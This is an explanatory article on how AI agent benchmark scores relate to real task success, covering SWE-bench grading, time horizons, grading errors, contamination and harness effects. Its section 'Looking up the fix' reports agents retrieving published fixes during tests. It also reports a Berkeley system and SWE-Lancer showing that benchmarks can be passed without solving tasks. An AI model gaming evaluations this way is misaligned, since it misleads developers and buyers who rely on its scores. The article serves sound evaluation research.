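# Benchmark scores and real-world task success for AI agents

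## How an agent benchmark turns a task into a score

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or files, rather than giving one answer. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, plus a method of marking attempts at them, used to compare agents. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, regulators and forecasters rely on those scores to judge what agents can do. Most of them want to know whether an agent finishes real work, and how much a score tells them about that depends on how it was produced.

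A model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so it works through a harness, also called a scaffold. This software passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and limits time and spending. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the agent under test as the harness and the model together, so a score reflects both. The environment is the computer, website or database in which the agent acts. The grader, which can be automated tests, another model or a person, decides whether an attempt passed. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the grader marks as solved, usually with one attempt per task.

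### One task, from issue to verdict

SWE-bench, for example, is a benchmark of software repairs drawn from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs in a project by opening issues. Programmers submit fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes that the project's maintainers may merge into the main code. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and kept only the tasks that installed successfully and had at least one test go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

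Some SWE-bench tasks were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers checking each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a severe problem in it.

One of the remaining tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. According to the error message, the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value.

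The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of SymPy as it stood before the repair. It sees neither the human fix nor the tests. The agent chooses its own steps from there. *SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on an early harness, includes a transcript of an agent working on a different SymPy bug. The agent wrote a short script to reproduce the fault, ran it, confirmed the wrong output and searched for the file that held the faulty code. For `kernS`, an agent has to find the path through the function on which `kern` never gets a value, and change the code there. It then submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

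The grading program takes a fresh copy of the old code, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Some of these, the fail-to-pass tests, failed before the human fix and passed after it. For `kernS`, the deciding test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the fix, and are included to detect whether the patch breaks the rest of the library. A typical task in the full benchmark has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

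The grader marks the task as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. A patch scores zero if it repairs `kernS` but breaks one other tested function, or if the program cannot apply it to the code. The agent's account of its work does not affect the score. Anthropic illustrates this rule with an agent that books flights. The agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

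### Why 60% is not 60% of real issues

The score is the number of resolved tasks divided by the total number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, 60% means 300 of 500 tasks resolved. But the research group Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, so 60% in its runs means about 290.

Every issue in the 500-task set is one that somebody managed to fix, in a project that writes tests, with a description clear enough for three outside reviewers to approve. The set is therefore far from a random sample of all issues, so a 60% score doesn't show that the agent would resolve 60% of the issues in any software project. With a random sample, that estimate would be roughly right, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

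Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, analyzed the tasks left after this selection. Nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and five projects supply over 80%. About 87% are bug fixes, though working engineers also design and build new features. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and all of the code is public, so it was probably in models' training data. The annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks.

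The mix of short and long tasks can by itself change an agent's score substantially. An agent that resolves 64% of issues that take under an hour and 20% of longer ones would score 60% on SWE-bench Verified, where about 91% of tasks are short. At the same rates, it would resolve only 42% of a company's backlog in which half the issues are long. A buyer who knew the pass rate for each task length could estimate the result for their own backlog, but they can't do this from the overall score alone.

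### Four things people mean by success

Even when a benchmark has the right mix of tasks, "the agent resolved it" can mean several things. The narrowest meaning is that the output is correct. Hidden tests check this only for the cases they cover, such as whether `kernS` returns the right expression for the test's input and whether the other tested functions still work.

A benchmark score can differ from the judgment of the person who asked for the work. A SymPy maintainer might reject a correct patch because it is hard to read, or because it fixes the one reported input and leaves the underlying mistake in place. The reverse can also happen. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

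Whether an agent saves time or money also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a developer needs *h* minutes to fix a bug by hand and *c* minutes to check an agent's patch, and the patch is good with probability *p*. If the check catches every bad patch, and the developer then fixes the bug by hand, using the agent takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*h* minutes on average. This is less than *h* only when *c* is less than *p* × *h*. Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer about 15 minutes. If an agent is right 60% of the time on a 15-minute bug, it saves time only if checking takes less than nine minutes.

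In the most demanding sense, success means that people can leave the agent to do the job unattended. Nobody checks the work, so it matters how often bad work goes unnoticed and how much harm it does. It also matters whether the agent would succeed at the same job again, and a benchmark can't measure that with one attempt per task.

A result can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. For example, a half-right draft can save someone an afternoon, and a correct patch can go unmerged for months. Most coding benchmarks measure correctness, but people who claim that agents can "do" some share of a job are usually assuming success in one of the other three senses.

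### Time horizons

Percentage scores also depend on how hard the tasks are, so 60% on one benchmark is not comparable to 60% on another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to address this by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

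Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on tasks ranging from decisions of about a second to about 30 hours of work. The length of a task is the geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 of the 169 tasks because they had no usable human times for them. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. If a task was graded on a scale instead of pass or fail, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance.

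For each agent they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the passes and fails:

*p* = σ( *β* (log *h* − log *t*) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. Fitting the curve to each agent's results gives *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.8, which with natural logarithms is given by log *t* = log *h* − 1.39/*β*.

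Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The gap between the two matters in practice because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Those two figures imply a *β* of about 1, and the same curve gives roughly a one-in-five chance of success on a four-hour task. These figures are now out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

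METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

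The human in the comparison is also new to the project, as a freelancer might be. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task rated at two hours would take an experienced maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The tasks are tidy, too. The researchers rated most of them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or a need to coordinate with others in real time, and found that each extra point lowered success by about 8%. Their tasks averaged 3.2 points, while they put writing a good research paper at between 9 and 15.

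### Better, how good, how fast

People may use a benchmark score to claim that one agent is better than another, that an agent reaches a stated level of ability, or that agents are improving at a certain rate. Evidence that is enough for one of these claims may be worthless for another.

Ranking agents requires fewer assumptions than any other use of benchmark scores. The order will still hold if the tasks are unrepresentative, as long as any distortion affects all the scores in the same way. But the agents must be tested on the same tasks under the same conditions. SWE-bench has a "Bash Only" leaderboard for comparing models directly, because its full leaderboard mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review them.

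Measuring how good an agent is is much harder, since every error in the tasks and human times directly affects the answer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and included the uncertainty in human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

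Measuring the pace of progress requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, and percentages do not provide one. A ten-point rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of an agent's failures, while a ten-point rise from 85% to 95% removes two-thirds of them, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which is the bigger advance. Time horizons measure progress in doublings instead of points, which also keeps a uniform error in the human times from affecting the measured pace. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be too, but the number of months between doublings would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. Kwa and colleagues likewise trust the slope of their trend more than any single model's horizon, because an easy batch of tasks raises all the models' horizons together.

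Errors that change with the length of the task do not cancel in this way. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, against 104 days on their own tasks for models of the same period. They attributed the difference to annotators underestimating how long tasks take, especially the easiest ones. This made the weaker models look weaker than they were, and the improvement steeper. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty for the AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Estimates of the pace of improvement still seem more reliable than estimates of the level, but a doubling between 2 and 30 minutes represented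 less progress than a doubling does now.

### Predictive validity

A score can be precise and fair without predicting anything outside the test. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well a score predicts an outside result. A call centre could measure this by giving every applicant a typing test, hiring people without looking at the results, and a year later comparing the scores with the number of customer problems each person has solved. If the fast typists solved more, the test has predictive validity for that job. If not, the test doesn't help with hiring, though it may still measure typing well. The call centre has to hire without looking at the scores because if it took only fast typists, it would have no slow ones to compare them with.

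*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, where the outside result is performance in real use. An equivalent study would have several agents with different benchmark scores each work on the next hundred issues in a company's queue, then count the patches the company accepted or the hours it saved. The findings would apply to that kind of work, since a benchmark of Python repairs might predict success at Python repairs but not at bookkeeping.

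A correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness can be misleading, because newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything. Across a wide enough range of models, almost any benchmark will show one. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which covers tests of common sense in language models, not agents, therefore also checks for incremental validity, meaning whether a benchmark adds information beyond general measures of capability. This is more useful to a buyer choosing between two leading agents. The paper also warns that better annotation of a test does not by itself establish a link between its scores and outside results.

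## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and shortcuts

A benchmark score can be wrong even about the benchmark's own tasks. The grader may reject correct work (a false fail) or accept incorrect work (a false pass). An agent may also pass because its model saw the answer during training or because the agent found it while working on the task. Auditors have found all of these problems in widely used agent benchmarks. Most of the evidence concerns software repair, where outsiders can rerun the tests on published patches.

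### How grading errors change a score

Let *s* be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, *f* the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and *g* the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The score adds up the correct solutions that survive grading and the wrong ones that slip through:

observed score = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*g*

If an agent solves half the tasks, and the grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the agent scores 55%, with 45 points from correct solutions and 10 from wrong ones.

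A perfect agent (*s* = 1) would score 1 − *f*, or 90% in this example, which is the benchmark's ceiling. An agent that solves nothing would still score *g*, or 20%. The formula equals *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*s*, so any real gain is multiplied by 1 − *f* − *g*. With these error rates, an agent that improves by 10 points gains only 7 on the benchmark.

The errors cancel out when *s* equals *g*/(*f* + *g*), which is two-thirds here. Agents below that level score too high, and agents above it score too low. An agent that actually solves 90% of the tasks would score 83%, and more than half of its recorded failures would be grading errors. An audit of the tasks that strong agents fail will therefore find many faults even if most grades are correct.

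The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across tasks and agents. In practice, false fails cluster in certain faulty tasks, and false passes depend partly on what an agent does, so *g* especially can vary between agents.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 500-task benchmark, which the company had helped create. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

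They found serious faults in at least 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required some detail of the human fix that the description never mentioned. In 26, the tests were too wide because they also checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. The other seven had assorted problems.

One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user asked for its diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. If an agent's patch does the same job without a function of that name, the tests crash before they check anything.

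The tests for one SymPy task check more than the task description asks for. The original pull request fixed three separate problems in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

These tasks had already passed the 2024 screening. SWE-bench's own automatic check could not have caught them either, because the human fix passes even when the tests are arbitrary. Finding a test that is too strict requires trying a different correct solution.

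If no agent can pass the 82 faulty tasks, the audit implies a rough ceiling of 83.6% for the benchmark (418 of 500 tasks), only 2.7 points above the top score of 80.9%. The audit's 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the 362 tasks it left out, because o3 solved those reliably, which means their tests accept at least some patches.

But 83.6% is the ceiling only if an honest agent fails every faulty task. OpenAI describes these tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be passable. An agent might name its function `get_annotation` by luck, or fix the neighbouring bugs in `nthroot_mod` as well. Each faulty task that an agent can pass this way raises the ceiling by 0.2 points.

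GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82 faulty tasks, an agent that passed them and every sound task would score 89.8%. Such passes also change how much room for improvement is left. An agent that scores 80% has failed 18 sound tasks if all its passes were on sound tasks, and 49 if 31 of its passes were on faulty ones.

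### Answers in the training data

At least one of GPT-5.2's 31 passes seems to have come from memory. The tests for this Django task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, then added it.

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers are in the model's training data. It is hard to avoid when the benchmark uses public code, as SWE-bench does. A model trained on the human fix may also pass a faulty test by reproducing a detail that the test requires but the task description leaves out.

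OpenAI built an automated probe to see how far the problem went. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, human fix and tests, and over 15 turns it tried different ways of getting each model to reveal what it remembered. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the questioned model had revealed, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

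All three models had been trained on some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix a human had written when given a short phrase from one task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

The probe does not measure how much contamination raised any model's score. OpenAI gives examples of tasks that each model could recite, but no count. A model may recite a fix after 15 turns of prompting but not use it in an ordinary attempt, or it may have learned something useful from a fix it can't recite. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen.

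A remembered fix is usually correct, so it isn't strictly a false pass. But if *s* is the share of tasks that an agent can work out for itself, a remembered fix affects the score in the same way as a false pass. Buyers care about that share because nobody has published fixes for the bugs in their own code.

Contamination also affects older tests that ask a model to write a short program. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most similar to training data and on those least similar. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because familiar kinds of problems may also be easier. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both added notes about memorization to the coding scores they published in their 2026 model launches.

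### An 80% score with 30% of tasks broken

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks in several programming languages. In its probe, OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

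For this audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks by comparing the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents with access to each project's code then investigated each flagged task several times. A researcher made the final judgment and counted 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 (34.1%) as broken.

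Some faults make a task unfairly hard. The tests may be too strict, or the description may leave out a requirement or mislead the agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project in which the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Other tasks have tests that barely check the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass.

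The top agent scored 80.3%, which is about 587 passes. Only about 512 tasks, or about 70%, were sound, so the agent must have passed at least 75 broken ones.

Lenient tests explain part of this. The engineers identified low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. If agents could pass these tasks but no other broken ones, the ceiling would be between 75% and 77%. The top-scoring agent exceeded that, so it must also have passed some unfairly hard tasks.

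An agent can do that honestly if it follows the conventions of the surrounding code and happens to match what the hidden tests require. It can also do it by remembering or looking up the human fix. That fix passes all the tests, however odd they are, so the ceiling does not apply to an agent that has it.

OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks from either audit, as Ganhotra notes, so outsiders cannot recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks. A cleaned-up successor, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), appeared in October.

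### Wrong patches that pass

False passes are harder to notice than false fails, since developers have little reason to investigate a success. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for false passes in SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write extra tests for code that each fix affects but the existing tests never run. They then had it write deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and add tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks.

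In one Django task, the agent had to change how the framework passes a password to the program for the PostgreSQL database. The code must first convert the password to text, because the Python function involved accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting it.

Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

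One in every five passes was false, but *g* is higher than that because it is a share of the agent's failures, which are far fewer than its passes. If the grader made no other mistakes, the leading agent really solved 62.2% of tasks and failed 37.8%. It got credit for failures on 16.6% of all tasks, so *g* is about 44%. A real gain of 10 points would then add only 5.6 points to the score.

Adding the false fails from OpenAI's audit makes this worse. With *f* at 16.4%, the agent's real success rate is about 74% and *g* is about 65%. The published score of 78.8% would be fairly close to the real rate because the errors nearly cancel, but a real gain of 10 points would raise the published score by less than two. This calculation is rough because it combines two separate audits and assumes that errors fall evenly across tasks, but it shows that a score can be about right and still be nearly useless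 for measuring improvement.

Other estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an average of 7.8% for three systems on SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* (2025), which also generated extra tests, found weak tests in only 26 of the 500 tasks and rejected 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks. *SWE-Proof* (2026) has the highest figure, 26.8%. Its AI auditor wrote new tests for each passing patch, looking for one that the patch failed but the human fix passed.

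The estimates have tended to rise as researchers searched harder, which suggests the early ones were too low. The highest may be an overestimate, because two correct fixes can behave differently in a case the bug report never mentioned, and the method in *SWE-Proof* would count one of them as wrong.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some depended on behaviour specific to the human fix. The team revised or removed those tests before reporting its main results. Its figure of about 20% is probably the best available for agents of that period, but some of the patches its tests rejected may have been valid.

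### Looking up the fix

Most of these coding tasks are bugs that somebody has already fixed in public, so an agent may be able to find the fix instead of working it out. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. It differs from contamination because the agent gets the answer during the test, so even a model trained on clean data could do it.

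*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Jain at the AI coding company Cursor, measured how often an agent retrieves the published fix for a benchmark task. An AI auditor read all 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro, and was not told which runs had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the published fix in 63% of the successful runs. When Jain's team blocked access to sources of the fixes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

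The agent had retrieved the fix in about 400 of its 637 successful runs (63%), but it lost only about 100 passes when it could no longer do so. It could apparently pass most of those tasks without the lookup, by solving them or perhaps from memory. The fall in the score is therefore a better measure of the inflation than the 63%, though it may be slightly too high because the restrictions also removed legitimate help, such as online documentation.

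Even the sealed score of 73.0% is above the 70% an agent could get by solving only the sound tasks, so some combination of lenient tests, lucky matches and memory must still have raised it.

Looking up answers also makes progress seem faster than it is, because newer Claude models did it much more than older ones. Jain's team ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in other programming languages. With open access, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 91.2%, a gain of nearly 15 points. With the answers sealed off, they scored 76.1% and 82.0%, a gain of about six points, well under half the gain with open access.

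Rankings can also change. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, was level with GPT-5.4 on the open version, at about 79%, but 3.6 points behind on the sealed version. Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings because it promotes its own private benchmark. But the largest gap it reported on SWE-Bench Pro, 20.7 points, was for its own model, which makes the findings more credible. The size of the gaps also depended on the instructions, and agents tried to look up answers more often when Jain's team told them to keep working without stopping.

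The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the fixes. After the company substituted a different benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in all four agent benchmarks it uses. The developer repaired the test environments before scoring its models, then checked the runs for looked-up answers and found no significant cheating. SWE-bench's maintainers have also removed later project history from their test environments.

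### Faults in other agent benchmarks

Benchmarks for other kinds of work have similar faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist is used to check three things: whether an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested (task validity), whether the grader passes an attempt if and only if it solved the task (outcome validity), and how openly the developers report the benchmark's limits.

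Seven of the ten benchmarks had faulty tasks, and seven had faulty grading. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight had unacknowledged weaknesses in their design. Zhu and colleagues chose popular, openly available benchmarks, so the proportions may not hold for agent benchmarks in general. Still, all ten had either been used by large AI developers or won academic awards.

The errors went in both directions:

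| Benchmark | Type of task | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Customer service | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the size or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
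| OSWorld (Chrome) | Using a web browser | Live websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |

In τ-bench, some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty answer also leaves the database unchanged, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that solves nothing scores *g* in the formula, so running one is an easy way to find a benchmark's floor.

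SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, did not fully separate agents from the tests that graded them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained near-perfect scores on seven of eight major agent benchmarks, and 73% on the eighth, without solving any tasks. Their system was built for that purpose, so the result shows that this is possible but not how often ordinary agents do it. Jain's audit is better evidence of how often it happens.

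The checklist has also helped developers fix benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues used it on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, and removed a 33-point overestimate. Newer benchmarks have adopted it during design. For example, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) assesses its own tasks, grading and reporting under the checklist's three headings, and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

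### The Terminal-Bench repair

Audits usually estimate the effect of faults without fixing them. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, is an exception because its maintainers repaired the tasks and ran agents on both versions.

Version 2.0 was itself meant to improve on a faulty predecessor. Terminal-Bench (2025) gives the example of a task that involved downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its bot defences, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next.

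Six months later the maintainers fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine of these tasks relied on outside resources that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In the rest, the instructions did not match the tests. One asked for a PostgreSQL database query but tested for the format of a different system, Spark SQL.

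Most of the agents that the maintainers tested scored higher after the repair. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, or about 11 more passes on 89 tasks. The other 17 of the 28 repairs therefore gave it no net gain, presumably because it had already passed some of those tasks and still could not do others. Treating all 28 faulty tasks as impossible would put the maximum score on version 2.0 at 69% and overstate how much the faults lowered scores.

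The repair made little difference to the ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on the two versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. But stronger tests on SWE-bench Verified moved the leader down to fifth place, partly because the top five agents there had started within 2.4 points of one another.

Undeserved passes are probably a bigger problem than false fails for someone who only wants to know which agent is better. A missing file or a wrong instruction hinders every agent that attempts the task, but lenient tests and available answers help some agents much more than others, depending on how careful their patches are and how readily they look for a published fix.

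After the repair, each of the 89 tasks had been solved by at least one agent, which is good evidence that none was still impossible. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists 87.4%, by GPT-6 Astra, as the best score by September 2026. That leaderboard is now an archive, and Terminal-Bench's current instructions are for version 4.0.0.

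## How the software and setting around a model change its score

Even with sound tasks and a fair grader, changing the software around a model (the harness), its budget or its environment can change its score. The budget is how much reasoning, time and money the agent may use. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup.

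### Swapping the harness

To compare agents under common conditions, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models across nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Only two of the benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of these models in the same harness. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

On two of the benchmarks, a harness built for that kind of task usually scored higher than a general-purpose one. It did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. It also cost more in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On a benchmark of website tasks, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

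Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that even this large budget paid for only one run of each combination. That matters because an agent can take different steps each time it attempts a task, and some tasks pass on one run and fail on another with the same setup. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three harnesses that developers use, then repeating the runs unchanged. Swapping the harness changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same setup did.

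*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports figures from an earlier version of that study. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness and rerunning the same one each changed a median of 13% of outcomes, or about six tasks. If each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss, the score will typically move by two or three tasks, or about five points. A five-point gain from a new harness, after one run on a set that small, is therefore weak evidence that the harness is better.

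Where Liu and Han had enough data to set an upper limit on the score difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points. The exceptions were particular pairings of harness and model. OpenCode, one of the three harnesses, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 private tasks to test many programmers' assumption that a model works best in its developer's own harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. With so few tasks, the Opus result is compatible with Anthropic's harness being anywhere from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better. In Anthropic's harness, Opus scored 9 points lower on repairs to existing projects but 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose to split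 the tasks this way after seeing the data, so this pattern needs a new test.

A harness can matter much more when a task produces more text than fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This can happen on long jobs, as the agent reads files and test results. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two harnesses. One passed the model the whole conversation in order. The other shortened older results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a very small window and eight minutes per attempt, the same model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first harness and 72 with the second, a gain of 17 percentage points. Current models have much larger windows, so the gain would probably be smaller on tasks that fit comfortably within them.

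### Nineteen models in five harnesses

ShellBench applies the comparison to everyday work. Its developers grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by subject and wrote 100 tasks based on the patterns. The request in each task is short, with a median of 43 words, but most come with a workspace of emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages, some of them out of date or contradictory. Ninety of the tasks have a list of checks for correctness and safety, and an attempt must meet all of them to pass.

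The first results, which Koc (2026) announced in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, covered 12 models in five harnesses and 53,100 graded runs. A December revision, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, added seven models and brought the total to 84,600 attempts. The best average stayed at 62.5%. These are the pass rates of the five leading models:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
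|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 60.6% | 54.6% |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 56.8% | 63.7% |
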